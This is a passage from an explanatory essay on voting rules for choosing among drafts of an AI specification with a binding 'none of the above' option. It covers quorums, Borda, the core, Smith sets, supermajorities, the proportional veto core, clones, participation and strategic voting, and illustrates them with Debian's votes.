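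Rankings also gave a clearer result than approvals would have. Proposal 5 led proposal 6 by only 281 to 276 in the number of developers who ranked each above N, but won their head-to-head comparison by 210 to 130. The two measures also put different proposals second. Nine more developers accepted proposal 6 than proposal 2, but proposal 2 beat it head-to-head by 178 to 173.

The threshold depended on which document the text would go in as well as on what it said. Proposals 1 and 7 would both have restricted AI-written contributions, though proposal 1 went further. Proposal 1 needed a ratio of 3 because it would have changed the Social Contract, while proposal 7 needed only a simple majority. The higher threshold didn't change the result, since proposal 1 also fell short of a simple majority. But an AI company that required a supermajority for its hard rules would have to stop people from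 avoiding that requirement by putting the same restriction in another document.

### A quorum for each option or for the whole vote

A quorum for the whole vote cancels it if too few people take part. Debian's quorum applies to each option separately. In *The Debian Voting System*, Voss quotes the reason given for introducing it, to remove proposals with too little approval before comparing the rest. If fewer people vote than the quorum requires, N wins under either kind of quorum, because no option can have enough supporters. The two kinds can give different results only when turnout meets the quorum.

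A quorum for each option can eliminate the most popular draft. In an example from *Per-option quorum* (Voss, 2011), 25 people vote on drafts X and Y and none of the above (N), and a draft needs 20 people to rank it above N. Fifteen voters rank the options Y, X, N, and ten rank them X, N, Y. Y beats both X and N by 15 to 10, but only 15 people rank it above N, so officials drop it and X wins. Voss concludes that such a quorum can prevent a Condorcet winner from winning, although moving an option up a ballot never hurts it. The result here is not so bad, since everyone accepts X and ten people refuse Y.

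In Voss's other, more worrying example, an extra voter causes their own favourite to lose. A draft with 44 supporters misses a quorum of 45, and a different draft wins after officials resolve a cycle. Then one more person votes, ranking the winning draft first but also ranking the excluded draft above N. The excluded draft now has 45 supporters and is readmitted. It still can't win, but its return changes the cycle, and a third draft wins.

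A quorum for the whole vote can give an option's opponents a reason to stay at home. In Voss, the quorum is 20 and only 19 people vote, all for the same option, so the vote fails. If one opponent of that option also comes and votes for N, their ballot completes the quorum and the option wins by 19 to 1.

Voss prefers a quorum for the whole vote because it is simpler and doesn't interfere with the way the Schulze method resolves cycles. With a binding N, though, a quorum for each option seems safer. Suppose the vote in the 100-voter example needs 80 ballots to be valid. If everybody votes, B beats N by 66 to 34. If the 34 who refuse everything stay at home, there are only 66 ballots and the fallback takes effect, so the 34 get what they want by boycotting a vote they would have lost. If each draft instead needs 50 supporters, B meets the quorum with 66 whether or not the 34 vote.

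Organisers can't simply copy Debian's formula, because the number of supporters it requires grows only with the square root of the number of voters. With 1,045 developers, a proposal needs support from about 4.6% of them. With a million users, it would need only 1,500 supporters, or 0.15%. This would stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but it wouldn't show that a specification had broad support.

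### Borda with none of the above

In a 2019 paper in the journal SAGE Open, Neatrour and Hulkower proposed a version of the Borda count with a binding N. Hulkower's article *Moving Beyond Plurality and Ranked Choice Voting*, in The Platform, explains how it works. Voters rank N along with the candidates, and tied candidates share the points for the places they occupy. Dodgson's method of 1873 was almost the same but scored ties differently.

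When tied options share points, every ballot is worth the same total, including one that ranks N first and ties everything else. Suppose the 34 voters who refuse every specification vote this way. Each still gives N 3 points, but now gives every specification 1 point. B stays at 184 points and N at 168, while C falls from 170 to 136 and P rises from 78 to 112, so B still wins.

Hulkower's own example has 6,400 voters and four candidates, Alice, Brent, Carla and Derek. None of the above (N) has the most first choices, 2,200, all from voters who rank the four candidates as tied. Brent has the fewest first choices, 900, but wins with 15,600 points. Alice gets 14,900, Carla 13,600, N 10,300 and Derek 9,600. N would have won under plurality, and Carla under instant run-off.

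Hulkower defends the Borda count with a theorem by the mathematician Donald Saari, which shows that Borda is the only method that meets four conditions. One condition, which concerns how strongly voters prefer one option to another, is that the group's order of two options may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many other options the voter places between them. This has some appeal when N is on the ballot, because a voter who ranks C above N and N above B expresses more than one who ranks C and B next to each other. But the number of options in between also depends on how many drafts the organisers listed, which doesn't reflect how strongly voters feel.

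A bigger problem is that N can lose even when most voters put it first. Suppose 60 voters rank the options N, X, Y and 40 rank them X, Y, N. X gets 140 points and N gets 120, so the group adopts a draft that 60 of its 100 members refused. If the 60 had left X and Y tied, N would have won by 120 points to 110. If N is binding, the result should not depend on whether voters who refuse every draft also say which one they mind least. Officials could fix this by dropping every draft that loses to N before adding up the points, though the count would then no longer meet Saari's conditions.

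The article does not say what should happen if N comes first. It says only that the paper considers several possibilities, depending on what is at stake in the election.

### The rules compared

The table also includes the plurality and run-off rules. "Two drafts" refers to the 100 voters, divided 25, 35 and 40, who chose between X, Y and N. In both results columns, N means the fallback takes effect. The last column shows whether a rule can adopt a draft that more than half the voters rank below N, assuming everyone ranks every option.

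| Rule | Three specifications | Two drafts | Treatment of N | Can adopt a draft most voters refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, N binding | N | N | A candidate | Yes |
| Plurality, N non-binding | P | Y | Reported only | Yes |
| Top-two run-off, open to N | N | N | A candidate | Yes |
| Top-two run-off, closed to N | C | Y | Kept out of the final | Yes |
| Instant run-off | N | N | A candidate that can go out early | Yes |
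| Choose, then ratify | N | N | The last opponent | No |
| Screen, then choose | B | X | A test before the choice | No |
| Debian's rules | B | X | A test with a quorum and sometimes a supermajority | No |
| Approval with a majority floor | B | X | The line between a tick and a blank | No |
| Condorcet's later count | B | X | The point where each ballot stops counting | No |
| Minimax | B | N | A candidate | Yes |
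| Schulze | B | N | A candidate | Yes |
| Borda | B | Y | A candidate | Yes |

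## Checking whether a majority would overturn the result

Suppose the group in the 100-voter example adopts B, as it would under screening, minimax, the Schulze method or the Borda count. The 56 voters who prefer C to B could then ask for another vote and win it. This is a bigger concern for a specification than for an elected official, because a company can revise a specification every few months, while an official usually serves a fixed term.

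### The core

The core is the set of options that no coalition with the power to change the result would agree to replace. The group's rules determine how large that coalition must be. Under majority rule, any 51 of the 100 voters can impose a change, so an option is in the core unless 51 or more voters prefer the same alternative to it.

| If the group adopts | A majority would replace it with | Votes for the change |
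|---|---|---|
| P | B, C or N | 74 |
| B | C | 56 |
| C | N | 60 |
| N | B | 66 |

All four options are in the left-hand column, so the core is empty. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) justify choosing a Condorcet winner when there is one by this kind of instability, since a coordinated majority can overthrow any other candidate. If there are no ties, the core under majority rule contains only the Condorcet winner, or is empty if there isn't one. For example, when a win for N means no agent, C beats every other option, so there are not 51 votes to replace it with any of them.

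Even when the core is empty, the group can change its decision only when the rules allow another vote. If they allow one vote a year, B will last at least a year. The bigger danger is that an empty core gives power to whoever chooses the next question. A company that dislikes B could hold a vote between B and C, which C would win, and then a vote between C and N, which N would win. A majority would have supported each result, but the company would have determined the final outcome by choosing the questions.

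### The Smith set

When the core is empty, a group can at least avoid results like P by choosing from the Smith set, also called the top cycle, which in the example is B, C and N. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, defines it as the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside it. The Smith set always exists. Again assuming no ties, it contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and at least three options otherwise.

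It is tempting to think that any option in the Smith set would be a respectable choice, but that depends on where N is.

| Position of N | What follows |
|---|---|
| Alone in the Smith set | N beats every draft |
| In the set with some drafts | At least one draft in the set beats N and at least one loses to it. Every draft outside loses to N |
| Outside the set | Every draft in the set beats N |

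The middle row needs a short proof. When N shares the Smith set with some drafts, at least one of those drafts must lose to N. If they all beat N, they would beat everything outside the set too, so the Smith set would not include N. If none of them beat N, N would be the Condorcet winner and the only member of the set. A rule that always chooses from the set can therefore still adopt a draft that most voters refuse. In the example that draft is C, which 60 voters rank below N.

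The guarantee is much better when N is outside the Smith set. In Debian's 2026 vote on AI-written contributions, the Smith set contained only the winner, Proposal 5. In the earlier example with drafts F, G and H, the Smith set contained all three drafts but not N. N still won under minimax, because minimax does not always elect a member of the Smith set.

N can also be in the Smith set when every voter prefers the same draft to it. In an example adapted from Miller, three voters rank the options X, Y, Z, N; Y, Z, N, X; and Z, N, X, Y. All three put Z above N, but N beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z, so all four options are in the set.

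Miller describes a stricter test, which removes any option that another option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The test would remove N here because Z beats both N and X, the only option N beats. In the 100-voter example, the test removes only P, so the group still has to choose among B, C and N. Minimax and the Schulze method are two ways to choose.

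### Why a shared scale is not enough

Black's theorem rules out cycles when voters' preferences fit a shared scale, meaning that when two options lie on the same side of a voter's favourite point, the voter prefers the nearer one. With an odd number of voters, the theorem also implies that the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

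In the 100-voter example, C is the favourite draft of 56 voters, including the two in the middle of the line, so it beats the other two drafts. The theorem doesn't show that the group would accept the draft it identifies, and in this example the group would not accept C.

A smaller example shows how N causes the trouble. Three voters consider a strict specification X and a lax specification Y.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
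|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | N | Y |
| Ben | Y | X | N |
| Cleo | N | Y | X |

Ana wants the strict draft (X), and would rather have none of the above (N) than the lax draft (Y). Ben wants Y but would accept X. Cleo wants neither draft, but minds Y less. Their preferences between X and Y fit the scale from strict to lax, as preferences between two options always do. Yet each option loses to another by two votes to one. Ben and Cleo prefer Y to X, Ana and Ben prefer X to N, and Ana and Cleo prefer N to Y.

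Moving N to another place on the line wouldn't help. With three options on a line, nobody whose preferences fit the line puts the middle option last, because it is always nearer to them than one of the ends. But Ana puts Y last, Ben puts N last and Cleo puts X last, so none of the three options can be in the middle.

Miller gives conditions that rule out a cycle among three options. For N and two drafts, there can be no cycle if nobody ranks N first, if nobody ranks it between the drafts, or if nobody ranks it last. A cycle therefore needs some voters who refuse both drafts, some who accept only one and some who accept both. A vote on specifications will often include all three groups.

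The US Congress may have had the same three rankings in the 1950s. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem, regularly proposed adding a ban on racial discrimination to bills that gave federal money to the states, including an education bill. In Miller's account, Northern Democrats preferred the bill with the ban, then the bill without it, then no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the bill without the ban, then no bill, then the bill with it. Republicans preferred no bill, then the bill with the ban, then the bill without it.

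No bloc had a majority. If Y is the bill with the ban, X the bill without it and N no bill, the Northern Democrats had the same ranking as Ben, the Southern Democrats the same as Ana and the Republicans the same as Cleo. Most members preferred the bill without the ban to no bill, but most also preferred no bill to the bill with the ban. The political scientist William Riker used this as an example of a real cycle, though Gerry Mackie has disputed many of Riker's cases.

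### How often to expect a cycle

Miller also gives a quick test for a cycle among three options. Two voters with opposite rankings cancel each other out in every comparison, so officials can set such pairs aside. In the 100-voter example, if we ignore P, 34 voters rank the other options N, C, B and 18 rank them B, C, N. Setting aside 18 of each leaves 64 voters: 16 rank the options N, C, B; 26 rank them B, N, C; and 22 rank them C, B, N. These three rankings follow the same circular order from different starting points. They produce a cycle unless more than half of the 64 voters share one ranking, and the largest group has only 26.

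The cycle occurs with anywhere from 23 to 65 people who refuse everything, not just 34, if the other 66 voters stay the same.

Cycles are less common than this example might suggest. If voters chose their rankings at random, a large group would have no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, half the time with 11, and 85% of the time with 50. Real voters do not choose at random, and Miller notes that even a slight tendency to share a scale makes cycles much rarer. Researchers have examined only a few sets of complete rankings, and those contain hardly any cycles that leave the group without a Condorcet winner.

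Still, researchers rarely have complete rankings to check, and a refusal option is the kind of option that stops voters from ordering all the options along one shared scale. The cycle in Bern's 2004 referendum also included the status quo. Organisers should therefore decide in advance how to resolve a cycle, though a short list of drafts makes one less likely.

### Requiring more than a majority

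Another way to prevent cycles is to require a larger majority to replace one option with another. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in the 1970s that, with m options, a cycle is impossible if a replacement needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the voters. That is more than two thirds for three options, 75% for four, and 90% for ten.

To prove this, suppose 100 voters rank the options W, X, Y and Z, and at least 76 voters agree with each of four comparisons: W above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W. At most 24 voters disagree with each comparison, so at most 96 disagree with at least one. At least four voters must then agree with all four, which is impossible in a transitive ranking because it would put W above itself.

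Exactly 75% would not be enough to prevent a cycle. If 100 voters split equally among the rankings WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, then 75 prefer W to X, 75 prefer X to Y, 75 prefer Y to Z and 75 prefer Z to W.

The mathematician Kenjiro Nakamura extended this to rules that don't depend only on the number of votes. A winning coalition is any group that can impose a change. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) gives Nakamura's 1979 theorem that a group can be sure of a non-empty core only if it has fewer options than this number.

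Majority rule among 100 voters has a Nakamura number of three because three majorities may have no voter in common, as with the majorities of 66, 60 and 56 in the example's cycle. The core is therefore certain to contain an option only when there are two options. If a change takes 76 votes, any four winning coalitions share at least four voters, but five may share none. The Nakamura number is then five, so the core is certain to contain an option when there are up to four.

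The theorem helps with some rules a company might consider. If a change requires a majority of users and a separate majority of staff, the Nakamura number is still three, because three majorities can lack a common member in each group. If every change also needs the company's consent, the company belongs to every winning coalition. The core is then never empty for any finite list of options, as *Computability of simple games* (2007) confirms. However, a result may be stable only because the company can block any change, which lets it keep its favourite in place once the group has adopted it.

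A high threshold causes a similar problem even when all voters have equal power. The next table shows which results in the 100-voter example would survive a challenge at each threshold.

| Votes needed to replace a result | Results nobody can replace |
|---|---|
| 51 to 56 | None |
| 57 to 60 | B |
| 61 to 66 | B and C |
| 67 to 74 | B, C and N |
| 75 or more | B, C, N and P |

If overturning a result required 76 votes, the level that rules out every possible cycle with four options, the group could not get rid of P, although 74 of its 100 members rank P last. As the threshold rises, B is the first option to become safe because its worst defeat is the narrowest. Minimax picks B for the same reason.

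When a change needs 67 votes, the result depends on which option is already in force. If N means keeping the August specification, the group keeps it, because B's 66 votes are one short. If the group had already adopted B, it would keep B instead. For this reason, Miller describes supermajority rules as biased towards the status quo.

In principle, a high quota can treat two options alike. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines a quota rule under which an option wins if it reaches the quota, and the two tie if neither does. But a group that has to run an AI system on some specification can't leave a tie unresolved, so in practice the group usually uses the fallback.

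In this example, requiring 60 votes to reopen a decision would work well, since it would protect B from the 56 voters who prefer C but let a majority of 66 replace N. However, the organisers have to set the threshold before they see the ballots, and no threshold up to 75% rules out cycles for every set of rankings of four options. A moderate threshold for reopening a recent decision, combined with a rule for settling cycles, seems better than a threshold high enough to prevent cycles.

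### Letting minorities block

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different test in 1981, in which a coalition's power to block an option grows with its size. Suppose T is a coalition among n voters, and S is a set of options, out of m in total, that every member of T ranks above option x. The coalition can block x if

|T| / n + |S| / m > 1

where |T| and |S| are the numbers of voters and options in the two sets. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition can block. With four options and 100 voters, the requirement works out as follows.

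| Options that the whole coalition ranks above x | Voters needed to block x |
|---|---|
| Three | 26 |
| Two | 51 |
| One | 76 |

P is eliminated at once, since 74 voters rank it last and 26 would be enough. C is also eliminated, because exactly 26 voters rank it last.

B survives. No voter ranks it last, and only the 34 who refuse everything rank two options above it, short of the 51 needed. The largest coalition that prefers any one option to B is the 56 who prefer C, short of the 76 needed. N also survives. No voter ranks it last, at most 40 agree on two options above it (B and C), and 66 prefer B to it. The proportional veto core is therefore B and N.

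Unlike the majority core, Moulin's core always contains at least one option when the list is finite. If it contains several, the group needs a way to choose between them. Here, B beats N by 66 to 34.

Researchers who use AI to help groups deliberate have recently become interested in the idea. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of a group's common ground, uses the Schulze method to choose between its drafts. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this method is too majoritarian, since even a slight majority can override a minority. They propose choosing from the proportional veto core instead, which excludes a statement if, for example, 30% of participants all prefer the same 70% of possible statements to it (strictly, the two shares must add up to more than 100%).

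They imagine an AI system that writes 99 neutral summaries of a discussion and one that insults a minority. The voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, so the Schulze method reduces the choice to the insulting summary or a neutral one, and a slight majority can choose the insulting one. Under Moulin's test, a small minority can block the insulting summary because they prefer all 99 neutral ones to it.

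An AI system can write endless statements, so nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues instead draw a sample of statements, then pick voters at random and have each strike out their least favourite of those left, until one remains. With high probability, the remaining statement is nearly in the core. The number of statements and voters needed depends on how close to the core the result must be, but not on the size of the population. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many statements and voters.

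The error of a statement is the share of voters one would have to disregard before no coalition could block it. In the 100-voter example, B and N have an error of 0, C has 0.01 and P has 0.49. C would join B and N in the core if just one of the 26 voters who put it last changed their mind.

To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds. As each voter, the model wrote a statement on a political topic and ranked all the statements. The researchers gave each rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. These are the average errors for abortion, one of six topics.

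| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A rule designed to choose from the veto core | 0.0008 |
| Borda | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| Instant run-off | 0.0203 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

Plurality did worse than picking at random on all six topics. The veto rule's success is less surprising, since the researchers scored every rule by the standard this one was built to meet. The voters were also simulated. The experiment supports using the veto core to choose between drafts, but it is not evidence about refusal because no voter could choose N.

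The researchers also asked a language model to write common-ground statements. These did fairly well for a mixed population. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives and the topic was abortion, statements from a model that knew only the topic had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement. A company that uses AI to draft a compromise specification should tell it who the voters are and still test the draft against the alternatives.

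### How much N should count

Moulin's test gives N the same weight as each draft, which leads to bad results when N is meant to be a real refusal. Suppose 74 of 100 voters refuse every draft, ranking the options N, C, B, P, and the other 26 rank them P, B, C, N. The 26 can block N because they prefer all three drafts to it. The 74 can block P and B, but they can't block C, because they prefer only N to it and would need 76 votes. The proportional veto core therefore contains only C, even though 74 voters prefer N.

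Adding drafts makes this worse, so a company could weaken N just by making the list longer. A coalition that objects to a draft only because it prefers N needs more than half the voters when there is one draft, more than 75% when there are three and more than 90% when there are nine. People who like all the drafts can block N with 26 voters out of 100 when there are three drafts, and with 11 when there are nine.

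Removing a draft can also have strange effects. If the organisers in the 100-voter example had left out P, which 74 voters rank last, there would be three options, and any 34 voters could block an option they all ranked last. The 34 who refuse everything would block B, and the 40 who accept both B and C would block N. Only C would remain, although 60 voters rank it below N.

Moulin's test can give options different weights. Chooi and colleagues weight each statement by how likely the AI system is to produce it, and stress that voters must find the weights broadly acceptable. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, uses a general version where each option has its own weight and the weights add up to 1. A coalition can block an option if its share of the voters plus the total weight of the options it prefers to that one exceeds 1. The organisers could therefore fix N's weight in advance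 and divide the rest equally among the drafts, however many there are.

| Weight of N | Weight of each draft | Options left in the 100-voter example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | B and C |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | B and N |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | N |

A weight of 1/2 lets any majority that refuses a draft block it, as a binding N should. But it also removes B, which 66 voters accept, so the group would get a minority veto that it may not have intended. The 34 who refuse everything prefer both N and C to B, and those two options have a combined weight of two thirds, so 34 voters are just enough to remove B.

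Another possibility, which Rossi studies in detail, is to weight each option by its share of first choices. N would then have a weight of 0.34, P 0.26, C 0.22 and B 0.18. B and N would again be left. Without P, only B would be left, so this version works better than equal weights when a draft disappears. A company also couldn't dilute N by adding drafts that nobody puts first, because those drafts would have no weight.

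First-choice weights also have a theoretical advantage. Suppose voters and options are points on a map, and voters prefer closer options. The total distance from the voters to any option in this core is at most three times the total for the best option, and no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee better. But "none of the above" has no obvious place on such a map, so this is a better argument for comparing drafts than for deciding whether to refuse them.

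With first-choice weights, the core can include an option that every voter ranks below some other option. Rossi shows that adding a tiny amount to every weight and then rescaling the weights fixes this without weakening the guarantee about distance. With 100 voters and four options, the amount must be less than 1/296.

If N is binding, leaving refusal out of the weights is simpler. The group can screen the drafts against N, then apply Moulin's test, the proportional veto core, to those that pass. If only B passes, it wins. If B and C both pass, as they do when a win for N means no agent, blocking either takes more than half the voters, so C wins as it would in a majority vote. Moulin's test gives minorities extra power only when at least three drafts pass the screen.

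## Checking whether copies, extra votes or insincere votes can change the result

A result can depend on things that ought not to matter, even if no majority wants to overturn it. The result might have been different if the organisers had left out a near-copy of one draft, if ten more people had voted, or if some voters had been honest about what they would accept.

### Copies of a draft

Suppose a company lists three versions of one specification that differ by a few words. Each version gets 20 first choices and N gets 40, so N wins a plurality count. But the 60 people who chose a version would accept any of the three, so each version would beat N by 60 to 40 in a head-to-head vote. If the company had listed only one version, that version would have won.

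The economist Nicolaus Tideman used this effect on purpose when he was 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman (1987) tells this story in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* and defines the property a voting rule needs to prevent this tactic from working.

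A set of two or more options, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an option outside the set between two of its members or level with one. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular option outside the set wins.

Whether options are clones depends only on how voters rank them, so options can be clones without being alike. In the 100-voter example, every voter puts P either first or last, which makes B, C and N a set of clones. But two drafts that differ by one clause are not clones if some voter accepts one and refuses the other, because that voter ranks N between them. Organisers therefore can't identify clones just by reading the drafts.

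Instant run-off is independent of clones. When officials drop one clone, its ballots pass to another, so the last clone left has all the votes it would have had alone. The last of the three versions above has 60 votes to N's 40. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that among rules that drop options one at a time by score, only instant run-off has a property of this kind.

The Schulze method is also independent of clones, as Voss notes of Debian's version, and so is Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the 100-voter example it accepts B over N (66) and N over C (60), then skips C over B (56), so B wins. Tideman could not prove independence when some majorities were the same size, but Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, achieved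 it for those cases with a special way of breaking ties.

Minimax is safe against pairs of clones but not against three or more. The earlier drafts F, G and H are clones, and N won under minimax only because the drafts beat one another by wide margins. If the organisers had left out H, F would have won by beating both G and N.

The Borda count has the opposite weakness, because a copy can help the original. Suppose a company that likes C adds C′, a slightly worse version that all 100 voters rank just below C.

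| | B | C | N | P | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points without C′ | 184 | 170 | 168 | 78 | – |
| Points with C′ | 228 | 270 | 228 | 104 | 170 |

C now wins easily, although 60 voters refuse it and nobody has changed their mind about anything.

Approval voting is harder to classify because the effect of copies depends on what voters tick. Tideman points out that voters might tick only their favourite, in which case copies split the vote as they do under plurality. If voters tick everything they rank above N, all copies get the same number of ticks, so adding one doesn't change the result. Screening also resists copies, because all copies of a draft get the same result against N and pass or fail together.

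Votes for refusal can split in the same way, as in the earlier single-mark count with three kinds of refusal. Suppose 40 people put the only draft, S, first, and the other 60 divide equally between the old specification, a redraft and no deployment. S wins a plurality count. If the 60 all rank the three refusals above S, however, each refusal beats S by 60 to 40, and instant run-off or the Schulze method would choose one of them. But some people who want a redraft may prefer S to no deployment. They rank S between two refusals, so the refusals are no longer clones and S has a better claim to win.

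Clones are one kind of spoiler, an option whose presence takes the win away from another option that would beat it head-to-head. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) states a condition that excludes spoilers. If a winning option beats a newcomer head-to-head, it must still be among the winners after the newcomer is added. Minimax, Schulze and ranked pairs all break this condition. The paper proves that no rule that treats voters alike and options alike can meet it without declaring ties that the ballots don't force. A group that needs exactly one specification therefore has to accept some risk of spoilers.

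### When more support makes a draft lose

A rule is monotonic if moving a winning option up on someone's ballot never makes it lose. Instant run-off fails this test. Suppose 39 voters rank the options S, T, N, 35 rank them T, N, S, and 26 rank them N, S, T. N is eliminated first, its votes go to S, and S beats T by 65 to 35. Now suppose ten of the 35 voters who put T first move S to the top, ranking the options S, T, N. T is then eliminated first, its votes go to N, and N beats S by 51 to 49.

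| | First choices | Goes out | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | S 39, T 35, N 26 | N | S beats T, 65 to 35 |
| After the switch | S 49, T 25, N 26 | T | N beats S, 51 to 49 |

S had won, but then lost because ten more people decided it was the best draft. Their switch weakened T, which S could beat, so S faced N instead and lost. With three options, a top-two run-off gives the same results.

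S was a doubtful winner to begin with, since 61 of the 100 voters ranked it below N. Screening would have dropped S and adopted T, which beats N by 74 to 26 both before and after the switch. If two more voters had switched, S would have passed the screen with 51 votes and beaten T. Under screening, extra support can't hurt S, because moving S up a ballot doesn't change how any other draft does against N. Plurality, Borda, minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method also have this property, called monotonicity.

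### When voting makes things worse for the voter

Participation is a similar test for people who might stay at home. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) define it in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* as the requirement that adding a voter who ranks x above y never changes the winner from x to y.

Instant run-off also fails this. Suppose that, of the original 100 voters, ten of the 35 who rank the options T, N, S don't vote. T goes out first with 25 votes, its ballots pass to N, and N beats S by 51 to 39. If the ten do vote, N goes out first and S wins, so voting gets them their last choice instead of their second.

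Instant run-off does pass a narrower test called positive involvement, under which a new voter who ranks the winner first can't make it lose. Screening fails even that. Suppose 100 people vote on S and T:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | S | T | N |
| 30 | T | N | S |
| 20 | N | S | T |
| 10 | T | S | N |

S ties with N at 50 votes each, so officials drop it, and T wins by beating N 80 to 20. Then one more person votes, ranking the options T, S, N. S now beats N 51 to 50, passes the screen and beats T 60 to 41, so the new voter has made their own favourite lose by voting.

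Switching to another rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one would not solve the problem. Moulin proved in 1988 that all such rules fail participation when there are at least four options and enough voters. Plurality and Borda satisfy participation, but they have worse problems with N.

Failures seem uncommon when there are few options. Holliday and Pacuit cite simulations of six such rules. With four options, five of the rules failed participation less than 4% of the time, and the rate rose with the number of options. They also argue that a low overall rate can mislead, because the rules being compared pick the same winner in most elections, and the rate matters more in the elections where the winners differ.

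Staying at home is rarely the best response. The newcomer in the last example could have ranked the options T, N, S, which would have kept S out and let T win.

### Ranking a rival below N

That ballot would have been insincere, because the newcomer prefers S to N. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable rule can always prevent voters from gaining by voting insincerely. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every possible ranking, always names exactly one winner, and lets each of at least three options win on some set of ballots. Under any such rule, either one voter's first choice always wins, which Grossi calls a dictatorship, or there are ballots on which a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

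The theorem applies even with only two drafts, because N counts as the third option. It doesn't apply to a majority vote between a single draft and N, where nobody can gain by voting insincerely. The theorem doesn't show how often voters could gain by voting insincerely, or whether they would recognise the opportunity.

Under screening, voters can easily recognise when an insincere vote would help them. Suppose 45 voters rank the options S, T, N, 40 rank them T, S, N, and 15 rank them N, S, T. Both drafts beat N by 85 to 15, and S beats T by 60 to 40, so S wins. But if T's 40 supporters pretend to prefer N to S, S loses to N by 55 to 45. Officials then drop S, and T wins. If S's supporters respond by ranking T below N, T also loses to N, by 60 to 40, and is dropped too.

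| | T's supporters are honest | T's supporters rank S below N |
|---|---|---|
| S's supporters are honest | S | T |
| S's supporters rank T below N | S | N |

In the bottom right corner, the group rejects both drafts although 85 of its 100 members accept both. Once either side's supporters have committed themselves, the other side's do better by giving way, because they prefer the other draft to N. As in the game of chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and N wins if neither does.

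The 15 voters who really do refuse both drafts have a reason to lie in the opposite direction. If they expect T's supporters to rank S below N, six of them can save S by ranking it above N, which gives it 51 votes. S's count against N would then overstate how many people accept S.

Other rules handle this case better. Instant run-off drops N first and elects S by 60 to 40, whatever T's supporters write below T. It has a property called later-no-harm, which means ranking more options below your favourite can't hurt your favourite.

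"Choose, then ratify" also removes the temptation for T's supporters to vote insincerely against S. If they help vote S down, the group gets N, which they like least. But if the group can try again with the remaining drafts, the temptation returns, because T would win the second attempt. The second attempt that let B win in the 100-voter example can therefore also encourage insincere voting.

Minimax and the Schulze method keep S as the winner here because its loss to N, by 55 to 45, is the narrowest defeat in the resulting cycle. But if S had 40 supporters and T had 45, T's supporters could make T win under either method by ranking S below N, even though S would still win if everyone voted sincerely.

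### Debian's choice of an init system

Debian's technical committee faced this problem in February 2014. Its eight members had to choose the default init system, the program that starts all the others when a computer boots, for the project's next release, mainly between systemd and upstart. N was then called "further discussion", and an option was eliminated unless it got more votes than N.

Debian's technical committee voted by email, and everyone could read the ballots. During the first vote, someone pointed out that one member, Colin Watson, could eliminate a systemd option by moving it from fifth place on his ballot to seventh, below "further discussion". Russ Allbery, another member, replied that this was a failure of later-no-harm, a known weakness of Condorcet methods, and he suspected that Debian had made it worse by the way it treated "further discussion" (Allbery, 2014, *Bug#727708*).

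That vote ended without a choice. Four members put "further discussion" first, as Ian Jackson (2014) announced, so at most four of the eight could have ranked any option above it. At least one of the four had an honest reason, since Langasek (2014) wrote that he wanted more time to draft something everyone could agree on. But someone trying to block systemd could have cast the same ballot.

The second vote listed only the init systems and "further discussion". *Bug#727708* (2014) contains the ballots, which Anthony Towns tallied.

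| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Garbee, Allbery, Armstrong, Packard | systemd, upstart, openrc, sysvinit, further discussion |
| Watson | upstart, systemd, openrc, further discussion, sysvinit |
| Barth | upstart, further discussion, systemd, openrc, sysvinit |
| Langasek | further discussion, upstart, systemd, openrc, sysvinit |
| Jackson | further discussion, sysvinit, openrc, upstart, systemd |

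Systemd and upstart tied at four votes each, and the chairman, Bdale Garbee, used his casting vote to choose systemd. But systemd had beaten "further discussion" by only 5 to 3. If Watson had swapped systemd and "further discussion" on his ballot, the two would have tied 4 to 4 and systemd would have been eliminated. Upstart, his favourite, would then have won without a casting vote.

In the message containing his vote, Steve Langasek said that if he had cared less about the integrity of the process, he might have ranked upstart first, "further discussion" second and systemd last. This wouldn't have changed the result, because his real ballot already put "further discussion" above systemd.

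Two weeks later, Thue Janus Kristensen proposed moving the test against the default option to the end of the count, so that only the winner would have to pass it. If upstart's supporters then ranked systemd below "further discussion", they might stop systemd, but they would get more discussion instead of upstart.

Jackson disagreed about the cause. In *Re: Debian's custom use of Condorcet and later-no-harm* (2014), he blamed the rule that an option must beat the default outright, and suggested letting an option survive a tie with the default. This would give the casting vote more power, since a chairman could adopt an option that only half the committee preferred to further discussion.

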